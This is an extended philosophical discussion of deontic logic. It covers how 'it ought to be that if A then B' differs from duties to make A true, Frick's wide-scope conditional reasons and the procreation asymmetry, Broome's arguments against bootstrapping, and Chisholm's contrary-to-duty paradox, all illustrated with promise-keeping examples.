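*Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* distinguishes cases in which "X leads to Y" means that X is the necessary means to Y, the best means or a good enough means. When X is necessary, we have the valid argument from O(B→A), but when X is only good enough, it is just a sensible option.

The best means is harder to classify. Small discusses a proposal that every means we choose is necessary for what we really wanted. On this view, if I drove to work because driving is more pleasant, my goal was to get to work as pleasantly as possible, and driving was necessary for that. Small replies that I needn't have had this goal. I might have taken the train because it is cheaper, without giving up any goal. His reply is convincing for most everyday choices. If someone is obliged to achieve B in the best way, the best means is necessary for fulfilling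 that obligation, but this follows from the stronger duty, not from A→B.

None of this applies to the promise rule, for a more basic reason. "A leads to B" is a claim about what happens if you do A, whereas O(A→B) is a claim about what ought to happen, and is true even of people who break every promise they make. So you can't use the rule as the premise that promising leads to meeting. To support that premise, you would need evidence about how people behave.

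### Conditionals about wants

A sentence such as "if you want B, you must do A" comes even closer to the misreading, because "must" applies to A and B is the purpose of doing it. Von Wright's example from 1963 is "if the house is to be made habitable, it ought to be heated". He took this to mean that heating the house is a necessary condition of making it habitable, and he called such statements anankastic, from the Greek word for necessity. In his related example of practical inference, someone wants to make a hut habitable, and it won't be habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it.

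Linguists now call sentences of the form "if you want B, you must do A" anankastic conditionals. *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals* describes the puzzle they raise. The "if" clause is about wanting B, but the whole sentence is about how A relates to B itself, and it isn't obvious how the words produce that meaning.

We can also use the same words to advise someone about a wish without telling them how to fulfil it. Small mentions an example that Anscombe credits to Anselm Müller, in which a woman goes to a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. We could advise her, "if you want to kill your parents, you ought to see a psychiatrist". Her wish is one of the facts of the case, and her aim is to get rid of the trouble. The advice doesn't mean that she needs a psychiatrist in order to kill them.

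If a conditional about wants is anankastic, it expresses B→A, meaning that A is necessary for B. In the hut example, the hut must be heated to be habitable, but heating it isn't enough, since it may still have no roof. Writing this as A→B turns the necessary condition into a sufficient one. Such conditionals therefore support the valid argument from O(B→A), not the misreading of O(A→B).

An obligation of the form "if you want X, do Y" also doesn't imply a duty to want X. Shackel (2018), in *Scope or focus?*, discusses the sentence "if you want to kill Auntie for her money, you ought to poison her". Philosophers often treat it as an obligation of a conditional, O(A→B), so that wanting to kill her doesn't make it true that you ought to poison her. The bare inference from O(A→B) to O(A) would imply that you ought to *want* to kill Auntie, and the because reading would add that the reason is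 that you are going to poison her.

### Compliance as something to produce

A reader may also understand the logic of O(A→B) correctly but treat compliance as a goal, with each instance adding to a total. If it is good that people keep promises, then perhaps there should be more kept promises, and you can't keep a promise without making one.

This misreading replaces O(A→B) with O(A∧B), which, unlike O(A→B), implies OA. If A is making a promise and B is keeping it, you can satisfy O(A→B) by making no promise, but O(A∧B) requires you to make one and keep it.

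Silva's discussion suggests why someone might overlook this. He defends the minority view that ordinary English "if" is the material conditional, and he thinks the form of "if" sentences leads people to reason from A to B. They may therefore not consider that A could be false. Without the two rows of the truth table where A is false, A→B is true only in the row where A and B are both true. A reader who ignores those two rows will think that O(A→B) and O(A∧B) are satisfied in the same way.

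Even someone who wants to comply has no instruction to promise. A→B follows from A∧B but also from ¬A, so in Kenny's logic "let it be that if you promise, you meet her" yields both "promise and meet her" and "don't promise". Promising by itself isn't a step towards compliance either, because it makes it possible to break the promise, and you then have to meet her to avoid doing so. The rule itself gives no reason to make A true, and whether there could be some other reason is a separate question.

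### "Ought B because A"

O(A→B) doesn't mean "ought B because A" either, although that explanation is correct in the promise example, where you ought to meet her because you promised.

"You ought to meet her because you promised" implies that you promised and that you ought to meet her. O(A→B) implies neither. O(A→B) can also be true when A has nothing to do with B, such as when A is "you whistle" and B is "you pay your rent".

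Contraposition also counts against this reading. A→B is equivalent to ¬B→¬A, so O(A→B) is equivalent to O(¬B→¬A). If the form O(A→B) meant that A explains a duty to do B, then O(¬B→¬A) would mean that not meeting her explains a duty not to promise. But while a promise on Monday can explain why you ought to meet her on Saturday, your absence on Saturday doesn't explain why you ought not to have promised on Monday. Since the two formulas are true in exactly the same models, we can't determine from either one which way the explanation goes.

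Shackel proposes describing this missing direction separately. In his terms, a duty's ground is what the duty depends on, and its target is what the norm applies to. If Fred is starving and you ought to feed him, the ground is that he is starving and the target is feeding him. In the promise example, the promise is the ground and the meeting is the target, and the misreading swaps the two.

Some norms have no ground in this sense. Shackel suggests that our beliefs are required to be consistent regardless of which particular beliefs we hold. We can still write this norm as an obligation of a conditional: it ought to be that if you believe something, you don't also believe its negation. The norm that you ought to believe what follows from your beliefs does have a ground, your existing beliefs, and its target is the new belief. Both norms fit the form O(A→B), so we can't tell from the form that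 only the second has a ground.

A ground needn't be a reason either. Suppose it ought to be that if you believe you ought to feed Fred, you feed him. Shackel counts the belief as the ground of this norm and the feeding as its target. But the reason you ought to feed Fred is that he is starving, not that you believe you ought to feed him.

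## Is there ever a reason to make the antecedent true?

Most people would deny that the obligation to keep promises gives you any reason to make them. This doesn't follow just from the fact that O(A→B) doesn't imply OA, because you can have a reason to do something without being obliged to do it. The prospect of breaking a promise counts against making it, but the prospect of keeping it doesn't count in favour. For example, if you can't be at the station at noon, that is a reason not to promise someone that you will be there, but if you are going to be there anyway, that is no reason to promise it.

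A reason to comply with the rule isn't a reason to promise, because you already comply if you promise nothing. One might expect a reason to transfer to A more easily than an obligation does, since a reason to eat is also some reason to eat a sandwich, even though other food would do. But in that case you have to eat something to stop being hungry, while you don't have to promise anything to comply with the rule.

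### Frick's conditional reasons

The philosopher Johann Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, uses promises as a model for reasons that depend on a condition. The article shares its title with a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), in which he explains the case of promising roughly as follows:

1. A promise gives the other person a claim to some future action of yours.
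2. Any reason to keep the promise depends on her having this claim.
3. If you make no promise, nobody has the claim.
4. So the promise-keeping rule gives you no reason to make a promise and keep it.

Before you make a promise you can't keep, nobody has a claim on you, so it is unclear how you could already have a reason not to make it. Frick's answer depends on the scope of the reason. Let R stand for "you have a reason to make it the case that".

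- Narrow scope, A→RB: if you promise to meet her, you have a reason to meet her.
- Wide scope, R(A→B): you have a reason to make it the case that, if you promise to meet her, you meet her.

On the narrow-scope version, you have no such reason until you promise, so nothing counts against making a promise you can't keep. Frick therefore chooses the wide-scope version, which gives you a reason before you promise anything.

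R(A→B) alone implies neither RB nor R¬A, and adding the fact that you promised isn't enough to get RB. Frick compares R to "necessarily". Necessarily, if there is water in the glass, there is something in it. But even if there is water in the glass, it doesn't follow that there is necessarily something in it. So he needs further rules of inference, which he bases on work by the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. These rules use an operator U, for "you can no longer change the fact that".

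| | Premises | Conclusion | In the promise example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | R(A→B) and UA | RB | You have promised and can't undo it, so you have a reason to meet her. |
| Rule 2 | R(A→B) and U¬B | R¬A | You can't meet her whatever you do, so you have a reason not to promise. |

Rule 1 plays the same role for reasons that holding the settled past fixed played for obligations. Rule 2 resembles the earlier proof of O¬A from O(A→B) and O¬B, except that the meeting is now impossible instead of forbidden.

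If you will be at the station whatever happens (UB), A→B is true whether or not you promise. If it is settled that you won't promise (U¬A), A→B is true whether or not you turn up. In both cases, there is nothing left for you to do to make the conditional true, so R(A→B) gives you no further reason to do anything, including promise.

Frick's main application is the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but none to create a person just because her life would be happy. If A is "you create a person" and B is "her life is worth living", Rule 2 gives you a reason not to create someone whose life can't be worth living, and neither rule gives you a reason to create someone happy.

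#### Limits of the two rules

Both rules apply only to what you can't change. Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, points out that this restriction may be too narrow. Suppose you could meet her on Saturday, but you know from experience that you won't bother. That also seems to be a reason not to promise, but Rule 2 doesn't apply because you could still go.

Rule 1, on the other hand, may apply too widely. Suppose you promise to meet her, but then the trains stop running and you can't get there. Rule 1 implies that you have a reason to meet her even though you can't. Frick says a possible advantage of the wide-scope version is that you can always comply with it by leaving A false, but this only helps before you promise. He takes no position on whether there can be reasons to do the impossible. Someone who thinks there can't be could restrict Rule 1 to cases where B is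 still possible.

A similar worry concerns means and ends. Some philosophers hold that you have a reason to make it true that if you have an end, you take the necessary means to it. John Broome gives requirements of rationality a similar wide-scope form. If Rule 1 applied, a murderer could acquire a reason to buy poison just by wanting someone dead. Frick doesn't accept this account, but he replies that as long as you can still choose whether to take the means, you can also give up the end, so UA is false and Rule 1 doesn't apply. That is plausible for plans, but less so for cravings you can't get rid of by deciding to.

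### Standards and values

Frick describes a promise, such as a promise to walk someone's dog, as creating a standard that your later conduct can meet or fail. You have a reason to avoid outcomes in which the standard applies and you fail it, but no reason to prefer meeting the standard to its not applying at all. A value to be promoted is different, because more of it is always better.

| Outcome | If promise-keeping is a standard | If kept promises are a value to be promoted |
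|---|---|---|
| You promise and walk the dog | you meet the standard | one more kept promise |
| You promise and don't walk the dog | you fail the standard | no kept promise |
| You don't promise | the standard doesn't apply | no kept promise |

If promise-keeping is a standard, it only gives you a reason not to promise to walk the dog and then fail to. If kept promises are a value to be promoted, you also have a reason to make the promise and keep it rather than make no promise.

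The other person's claim makes the standard apply. Frick holds that the standard covers every outcome in which this claim exists at any time, so a promise to someone who has since died still counts.

Standards needn't be moral. Frick also gives the example of a climber who would need an oxygen mask on Mount Everest. A broken mask is a reason not to climb, but owning a working one only removes that objection and is not itself a reason to climb. Similarly, people who say "you're going anyway, so why not promise?" are pointing out that a common objection to promising doesn't apply, but you may still have nothing to gain from promising.

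#### Better and worse ways of keeping a promise

You can meet some standards to different degrees. If you promise to pick someone up at noon and arrive at 12:05, you may still have kept your promise, though less well than if you had been on time. According to Frick, if you are going to promise, you have a contrastive reason to arrive at noon, meaning a reason to arrive then rather than at 12:05. But whether you would arrive on time or five minutes late gives you no reason for or against making the promise.

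We can't represent these judgements on a single scale of value. Suppose that having no reason either way means that two outcomes are equally good. Then making no promise and promising and being on time are equally good, and so are making no promise and promising and being five minutes late. Being on time and being late would then be equally good, even though we have a reason to be on time. So Frick has to say that the outcome without a promise has no place on the scale that ranks the other two.

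Frick also applies contrastive reasons to choices between promises. If you are going to make one of two promises, and you can keep one fully but the other only in part, you have a reason to make the one you can keep fully. This is a reason to make one antecedent true rather than the other, but not a reason to make either true.

Aaron tests this idea on a hiring case, since Frick treats adequate pay as a standard that applies once you hire someone. You will hire one of two freelance graphic designers for the same fee. After tax, one receives $4,000 and the other $5,000, and both amounts are clearly adequate. Both will buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's. Everything else costs the same, so both end up with the computer and $2,000. Aaron reports that, in his experience, people think it doesn't matter whom you hire. But if $5,000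 meets the standard better than $4,000, Frick's principle implies that you should hire the second designer.

Frick could reply that the two payments are equally adequate because they buy the same things. This saves the principle from the counterexample, but then the case doesn't support the principle either. Aaron thinks the same problem arises for promises kept to different degrees. Punctuality matters largely because the other person doesn't have to wait, and someone who only cares about good results can explain that too.

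### Does the principle explain the missing reason?

In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) find Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones but deny that the wide-scope principle helps explain the asymmetry. They argue that the account needs a further asymmetry to work, and that this further asymmetry is unexplained and in effect reaffirms the original one.

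In the promise example, R(A→B) neither gives you a reason to promise nor rules one out. It is consistent with R(A∧B), a reason to promise and keep your promise. So to conclude that there is no reason to promise merely in order to keep the promise, we must also assume that R(A∧B) is false.

Aaron makes a similar point about procreation by constructing a "negative" conditional reason, a reason to make it *false* that if you create a person, you don't make her happy. The only way to make this conditional false is to create a person and make her happy. If reasons can have conditionals as their objects, we need to explain why we have the positive reason but not the negative one. The scope of R doesn't explain the difference, because R takes wide scope in both.

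Frick recognises part of the difficulty when he notes that his notion of a standard is already asymmetrical, so using it without an independent argument would beg the question. For promises, that argument is the one about claims, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. If you are considering a promise you can't keep, the claim you would violate counts against promising even though nobody has this claim yet. One could similarly say that a claim you would satisfy counts in favour of promising. In both cases, the promisee would have the claim if and only if you promise.

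A defender of Frick can reply that hardly anyone believes that satisfied claims count in favour of making promises. This is a good reply for promises, and R(A→B) with the two rules describes our judgements about them well. But the defender is then using the judgement as evidence for the theory, so the theory doesn't explain it. The reply is also less useful for procreation, because some philosophers think that a happy life is a reason to create the person who would live it.

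### Kept promises as neutral

A→B is equivalent to ¬(A∧¬B), so someone whose goal is to make A→B true is only trying to avoid A∧¬B. This suggests a simpler account of promises, without conditional reasons, in which breaking a promise is bad, while keeping one and making none are both neutral. You then have a reason to avoid making promises you would break, but you gain nothing by making promises just to keep them.

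Aaron defends a similar account. Suppose you are going to bring your friend some cookies. You can promise this beforehand or just bring them, and the results are often equally good. She may be glad that you kept your promise, but she would have been just as glad of the cookies without it. But breaking a promise disappoints people and damages their trust, and it may also be bad in itself. So people who think we should promote what is good and prevent what is bad can agree that there is no reason to make a promise just to keep it. If this is right, the case of promising is no evidence that standards are a better model than values.

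Aaron concludes that the analogy between promising and procreation, which he traces to Jan Narveson in 1967, fails to support the procreation asymmetry. A kept promise adds nothing good to the outcome you could have had without it, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. One could answer that a happy life still doesn't make the world better overall, but Aaron replies that this claim needs evidence as much as the original one does. His objection doesn't challenge the judgement about promises, which he accepts.

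The simpler account also covers the person who could keep a promise but probably won't. Suppose a broken promise has a value of −100, and a kept promise and no promise both have a value of 0. If there is a 5% chance that you will break your promise, the expected value of making it is 0.05 × (−100) = −5. So the risk of breaking it counts against promising even when you could keep it. But almost every promise carries some risk, so someone whose only goal was to avoid broken promises would do best never to promise anything.

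"Broken promises are bad" is also a stronger claim than R(A→B). If broken promises are bad no matter who breaks them, you might have a reason to break one of yours to stop two other people from breaking theirs. R(A→B) gives you no such reason, because A and B are about what *you* promise and do.

### When there is a reason to promise

People often have good reasons to make promises. In one of Aaron's examples, your friend is having a terrible morning, and the only way to cheer her up is to promise to bring her cookies in the afternoon. You therefore have a reason to make A true by promising. We can find the source of this reason by changing one feature of the example at a time.

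Suppose she already expects you to come, so the promise wouldn't make her any happier. You would still keep it, and R(A→B) still holds, but you no longer have that reason to promise. Now suppose the promise would cheer her up, but you won't come in the afternoon. Her better morning still counts in favour of promising, though her later disappointment and the broken promise count against it, probably more strongly. So the reason to promise depends on how the promise affects her, not on whether you would keep it.

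Frick mentions a harder case, in which you make a promise in order to prove that you are trustworthy. Promising is not enough, because you also have to keep the promise, so you have a reason for A∧B. That reason is to let someone learn that she can rely on you, although it looks as if you were promising merely in order to keep your promise. If she already trusts you completely, or will never find out whether you kept your word, you have no such reason, but you would still have to keep any promise you made.

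The rule that promises must be kept does matter in these examples, because nobody would find a promise reassuring if people didn't accept that rule. But the rule applies equally to promises that no one wants, so it can't by itself give you a reason to make one. Similarly, contract law makes signing a contract useful to people who want to do business with each other, but it gives no one else a reason to sign one.

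Two of Aaron's examples confirm that the form of the conditional doesn't determine whether there is a reason to make A true. Let A be "you give someone a desire" and B "you satisfy it". There is no point in making someone who can't reach her nose want it scratched just so you can scratch it. But if learning an instrument would be good for a child, you have a reason to give her the desire to play one and then to help her learn. In both cases, you should satisfy the desire if you create it, but only the child gets something worth having that she would otherwise have missed.

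The kind of reason also matters. In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl (2017) distinguishes requiring reasons, which can ground an obligation, from commendatory ones, which can make an act praiseworthy without making it obligatory. He takes the claim that we have no reason to create happy people to deny only requiring reasons. There can be commendatory reasons to make a promise too. It may be kind to promise a lonely neighbour a visit even if nobody could demand it of you. But this reason also comes from what the promise does for the neighbour, who now has something to look forward to.

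Rewards can also give people a reason to promise. If someone paid you ten pounds for every promise you kept, you would have a reason to promise your friends trivial things that you were going to do anyway. Your reason would be the money, and the rule about keeping promises would stay the same.

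## Wide scope, narrow scope and Chisholm's puzzle

If you have promised to meet someone, you presumably ought to meet her. We can derive this from your promise and the narrow-scope formula A→OB, but not from your promise and O(A→B). That looks like a good reason to prefer narrow scope, but narrow scope also lets us derive duties that nobody has. A puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised in 1963, about a man who ought to help his neighbours, is a problem for both formulas.

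### Two kinds of detachment

In logic, detachment is the step from a conditional duty to an unconditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* distinguishes two principles of detachment, which need different extra premises.

| | Extra premise | Conclusion | In the promise example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual detachment | A | OB | You promised, so you ought to meet her. |
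| Deontic detachment | OA | OB | You ought to promise, so you ought to meet her. |

A→OB supports factual detachment, because OB follows from A and A→OB by modus ponens. It doesn't support deontic detachment, which would derive OB from OA and A→OB. Let A mean that you promise to meet a friend, and B that you meet her. Suppose you ought to promise but don't, and you have no duty to meet her. Then OA is true, A→OB is true because A is false, and OB is false.

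The wide-scope reading, O(A→B), allows deontic detachment but not factual detachment, the reverse of the narrow-scope reading, A→OB. From O(A→B) and OA, principle K gives OB. But O(A→B) and A don't give OB, because the fact that you made a promise doesn't mean you make it in every ideal world. So a new duty can arise from what you do if the scope is narrow, but has to come from another duty if it is wide.

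Ordinary conditionals with "ought" seem to be of both kinds. Shackel compares the sentence about poisoning Auntie with "if Fred is starving, you ought to feed him". If Fred is starving, we readily conclude that you ought to feed him, but we draw no such conclusion about poisoning Auntie. The usual explanation is that "ought" has narrow scope in the sentence about Fred and wide scope in the one about Auntie.

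### Bootstrapping

The best-known argument for wide scope concerns what John Broome called normative requirements. In Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements (Rationality, correct reasoning)*, he holds that these requirements, and not reasons, govern correct reasoning, and that philosophers have made mistakes by confusing the two. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* gives several examples, including these:

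- If you believe something, you ought to believe what obviously follows from it.
- If you believe that you ought to do something, you ought to intend to do it.
- If you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you ought to intend the means.

The simple versions are enough for the argument, but Broome's own versions contain more conditions. For instance, you have to draw a conclusion from your beliefs only if it matters to you whether the conclusion is true.

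Let A be "you believe that it is raining" and B "you believe that it is precipitating". Suppose you haven't looked outside and believe that it is raining only because you woke up gloomy. On the narrow-scope reading, factual detachment implies that you ought to believe that it is precipitating. But you have no evidence for that either, and you should instead give up your belief that it is raining.

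The narrow-scope reading has a worse problem, because every statement follows from itself. The requirement to believe what follows from your beliefs therefore includes "if you believe that it is raining, you ought to believe that it is raining". Read narrowly, this means that a belief you ought not to have becomes one you ought to have, merely because you have it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do has the same problem, because someone who wrongly believes that he ought to murder Auntie would be obliged to intend to murder her.

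O(A→B) avoids this, since you can comply by giving up the belief that it is raining. It also explains why the requirement still applies to people whose beliefs are unjustified. Suppose Mary and John both believe without evidence that it is raining, but only Mary believes that it is precipitating. Both are at fault for believing that it is raining, but only John violates O(A→B), because he is also inconsistent.

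#### Conflicting requirements

In *Requirements*, Broome (2007) gives a further argument for the wide-scope reading. Suppose you believe both that you ought to sign a contract and that you ought not to. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires you to intend to sign and requires you to intend not to sign. It also requires you not to have contradictory intentions, so you can't satisfy all three requirements. The sensible response is to give up one of your beliefs, but these narrow-scope requirements concern only your intentions. If the requirements have wide scope, giving up one belief lets you satisfy all three.

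This argument depends on the assumption that the requirements of rationality never conflict. Broome finds this plausible, but he does not find it plausible for every source of requirements. Legislators, for example, sometimes pass inconsistent laws.

Broome also appeals to the meaning of "requires". If prudence requires something of you, you can't be prudent without it. Suppose that if you jump from a plane, prudence requires you to have a parachute, and that you do jump. On the narrow-scope reading, prudence requires you to have a parachute, so you couldn't be prudent without one. But you could have been prudent without one by staying on the plane. So Broome thinks "requires" governs the whole conditional here, even though English puts it in the consequent. He doesn't regard these arguments as conclusive for every conditional requirement.

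Broome also proves that replacing a narrow-scope requirement with a wide-scope one never changes who is fully rational. The narrow-scope requirement applies only when A is true, so you violate it only if A is true and B is false. You violate the wide-scope requirement in exactly the same case. As Fink discusses in *The Property of Rationality*, it follows that knowing whether people are fully rational doesn't tell us precisely what rationality requires of them. The two readings differ about people who already fall short of full rationality, like the person with contradictory beliefs about the contract.

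#### Can wide scope bootstrap too?

Shackel reports two arguments that wide scope only delays the problem. One, from Patricia Greenspan, is that if you can't get rid of your wish to kill Auntie, the wide-scope requirement seems to imply that you ought to poison her. This resembles the earlier worry about Frick's Rule 1.

The other comes from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Suppose that believing you have most reason to do something gives you a conclusive reason either to drop the belief or to act on it. Dancy argues that as long as you keep the belief, you should act on it, so once again the belief makes itself true.

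Greenspan's argument is more worrying than Dancy's. We could answer it by denying that an unalterable wish creates a duty when the act is forbidden anyway, but then we would need more than O(A→B) to say when detachment is allowed. Dancy seems to treat the belief as fixed when it isn't. You can still give it up, so you have a reason to do one of two things, but we can't infer a reason to do either one in particular. If you couldn't give it up, his case would be like Greenspan's.

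### The symmetry objection

You can comply with O(A→B) by making A false or by making B true. This solves the bootstrapping problem, but it also seems to make two very different responses equally acceptable. Suppose you believe that you ought to visit your grandfather in hospital, but you don't intend to go. You could form the intention, or you could talk yourself out of the belief. Either way you would comply with the wide-scope requirement, but the philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that giving up a belief about what you ought to do just to avoid doing it is rationalisation, which is a vice.

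According to Niko Kolodny's version of the objection, you can satisfy requirements like these only by reasoning from the content of one attitude to another. If you believe that it is raining, you can conclude from this that it is precipitating. But if you have no belief about precipitation, you have nothing to reason from in the other direction. You could start from the fact that you lack the belief, but you may not have noticed this.

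A defender of wide scope can reply that O(A→B) rules out A without B but doesn't rank the ways of avoiding that combination. Rationalising is wrong because you change your belief without evidence, and a separate norm can forbid that. The better response also varies by case. You should visit your grandfather, but in the rain example you should drop the belief you started with, so a formula that always favoured B would give the wrong result there.

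The narrow-scope formula doesn't express the asymmetry either. If you talk yourself out of the belief that you ought to visit your grandfather, A is false, so A→OB is true and doesn't require anything of you. Shackel makes this point against both Schroeder and Kolodny. Supporters of narrow scope sometimes answer that dropping the belief escapes the requirement, whereas forming the intention conforms to it. Shackel agrees that the difference is real but points out that the formula doesn't express it.

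Kolodny has said that he was thinking of requirements on processes, which concern what you must do from now on, given what you believe now, rather than which combinations of attitudes are acceptable. This explains why dropping the belief can be the wrong response. But the arrow doesn't express "from now on", so we would have to add this to either formula.

#### Adding a direction

Broome had his own reason to think that O(A→B) was incomplete. Suppose you ought to believe that you have hands. "You believe that you have hands" is logically equivalent to "if snow is white or not white, you believe that you have hands". So if a normative requirement were just O(A→B), the fact that snow is either white or not white would require you to believe that you have hands. Because O(A→B) isn't sufficient for a normative requirement, Broome described the conditional in a normative requirement as a material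 conditional "with determination added, from left to right". According to *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, his relation implies the wide-scope conditional, O(A→B), but not the narrow-scope one.

*Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* objects that Broome says little about what this determination is. It proposes separating when a requirement exists from what counts as satisfying it. You violate a requirement to do B given A if you do A without B, and you satisfy it only if you do B. If you do neither A nor B, you neither violate nor satisfy it. This is similar to Frick's view that a standard doesn't apply to people who make no promise.

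Shackel locates the direction in his distinction between a duty's ground, such as Fred's starving, and its target, such as feeding him. He also distinguishes two ways a ground can matter. In a "focused" relation, as with feeding Fred, you ought to carry out the target if the ground holds. In an "unfocused" relation, as with poisoning Auntie, the ground must itself be something that ought to hold.

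On this account, supporters of wide and narrow scope can agree that a requirement runs from the belief that it is raining to the belief that it is precipitating. They disagree about whether the first belief is enough to make the second obligatory. Shackel objects that philosophers have used the single distinction of scope to express both the direction of a norm and the conditions under which its target becomes obligatory.

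Shackel seems right about the direction, which neither formula contains. The terms "focused" and "unfocused" add less, since they correspond closely to factual and deontic detachment. He acknowledges that they also don't explain why starving is enough for a duty and wanting to kill someone isn't.

### Chisholm's four sentences

Unlike the arguments so far, Chisholm's puzzle requires two conditionals. One of them states a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies when another duty has been broken. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". We need such duties because people often neglect their primary duties, and it still matters what they do afterwards.

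In Chisholm's story, a man ought to help his neighbours. Let G be "he goes to help them" and T "he tells them he is coming". The formulas below follow the English wording as closely as possible.

| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He ought to go. | OG |
| 2 | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(G→T) |
| 3 | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬G→O¬T |
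| 4 | He doesn't go. | ¬G |

There is nothing strange about this story. But standard deontic logic lets us derive a contradiction from it:

1. OG (sentence 1)
2. O(G→T) (sentence 2)
3. ¬G→O¬T (sentence 3)
4. ¬G (sentence 4)
5. OG→OT (from 2 by K)
6. OT (from 1 and 5)
7. O¬T (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬T (from 6 by D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. The argument for OT uses deontic detachment, which sentence 2 allows because it has wide scope. The argument for O¬T uses factual detachment, which sentence 3 allows because it has narrow scope.

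### Moving the "ought"

The four sentences seem to be independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. The man's staying at home doesn't imply that he should announce himself if he goes, and his duty to go doesn't imply that he should keep quiet if he doesn't. One could try to avoid the contradiction by changing the scope of one of the conditionals, but Loewer and Belzer (1983) show in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that every change of scope makes at least one sentence follow from another.

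| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Problem | Duty about telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(G→T) | ¬G→O¬T | contradiction | both OT and O¬T |
| G→OT | ¬G→O¬T | 2 follows from 4 | O¬T |
| O(G→T) | O(¬G→¬T) | 3 follows from 1 | OT |
| G→OT | O(¬G→¬T) | 2 follows from 4, and 3 from 1 | neither |

If sentence 2 has narrow scope, it is G→OT, which is trivially true because he doesn't go.

If sentence 3 has wide scope, it is O(¬G→¬T). Since staying at home is forbidden, this follows from OG by Prior's first entailment. O(¬G→T) follows too, so it also ought to be that if he doesn't go, he tells his neighbours he is coming. The wide-scope formula therefore doesn't express the contrary-to-duty obligation, which was supposed to distinguish staying at home without telling them he is coming from staying at home after telling them he is.

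*Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* argues that the two conditionals should have the same form, because the only important difference between them is whether the antecedent is obligatory, and that isn't a difference in what "if" and "ought" mean. This rules out giving one conditional wide scope and the other narrow scope. The remaining options, both wide or both narrow, still make one of the puzzle's sentences redundant.

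#### Rejecting D

The contradiction depends on principle D, so one could avoid it by rejecting D and accepting that the man has conflicting duties. But he doesn't seem to face a moral dilemma, since he can do everything right by going and saying that he is going. Moreover, in standard deontic logic without D, a single conflict of duties makes everything obligatory.

Rejecting D would leave another problem, the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a promise. On Monday you promise a friend to help her on Friday, and you always see her on Saturdays. You ought to keep the promise. It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise on Saturday. If you break it, you ought to apologise, and you do break it. It follows that you ought to keep your promise and that you ought to apologise. In the logic, these combine into a duty to keep your promise *and*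 apologise for not keeping it, so an ideal world would contain an apology for a breach that never happened there. The same thing happens if both conditionals have narrow scope, even though the duties then don't conflict.

### Which detachment to give up

If both kinds of detachment apply to both of Chisholm's conditionals, the story is contradictory however we formalize it. Logicians have therefore mostly defended one kind and rejected or restricted the other.

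One argument for deontic detachment is that the man can't escape a duty by neglecting it. He ought to go, and he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, so he ought to tell them. He has both duties even though he will stay at home.

Against this, Broome describes a case in which prudence requires you to go to the office today, and requires you to wear your suit if you go. But you are going hiking in the mountains instead. It seems wrong that prudence requires you to wear the suit, which won't keep you warm if the weather turns. Broome therefore rejects K for requirements, so his wide-scope requirements, unlike O(A→B) in standard deontic logic, support neither kind of detachment.

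Broome's example seems right as a point about advice. Wearing a suit makes sense only as part of going to the office, just as telling the neighbours makes sense only as part of going to help them. If the man tells them he is coming and then doesn't go, they will wait for him in vain. OT is still true in the sense that he tells them in every ideal world, but this is little help to someone who has decided to stay at home and wants to know whether to ring them.

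#### A stronger "if"

Supporters of factual detachment usually want to replace the material conditional with a stronger "if". *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) argues that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can get to from this one, not on a perfect world. If sentences 2 and 3 use a stronger "if" with "ought" in the consequent, 2 no longer follows from the fact that the man doesn't go. The four sentences are then consistent and independent, and we can conclude that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. But we can no longer conclude from his duty to go that he ought to tell them.

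One could instead put the stronger conditional inside O, which keeps deontic detachment. *Normative Requirements and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* tests this on "if you sin, you ought to repent", which becomes "it ought to be that if you sinned, you would repent". In an ideal world where you are a saint, you would sin only if you had a completely different character, and with that character you might not repent. The second sentence is then false, although it still seems true that sinners ought to repent. The formula fails because it depends on how ideal people would behave if they were less than ideal, whereas the duty to repent is about people who have actually sinned.

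#### Differences in time

Perhaps the man has both duties, but at different times. Loewer and Belzer use the example of Arabella, who ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and ought to call her if she buys it. If she doesn't buy it, she ought not to call. They suggest that Arabella at first has a duty to call, but once it is settled that she won't visit, she has a duty not to. If OT and O¬T likewise hold at different times, they don't contradict each other, just as a shop can be open on Monday and closed on Sunday.

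This describes many broken duties well. But Chisholm's man would normally tell his neighbours before setting out, while he can still go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a case from Prakken and Sergot that raises the same puzzle without depending on the order of events or on any particular person acting. There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood, and if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. In fact, there are dogs.

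The encyclopedia also describes a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only when A is settled. This resembles the rule Frick uses for promises you can't undo. *Conditional Obligation* (1983) instead makes detachment depend on which parts of the conditional are true and which are obligatory or forbidden. Either restriction allows some contrary-to-duty obligations to guide action without letting every wrong act create a duty.

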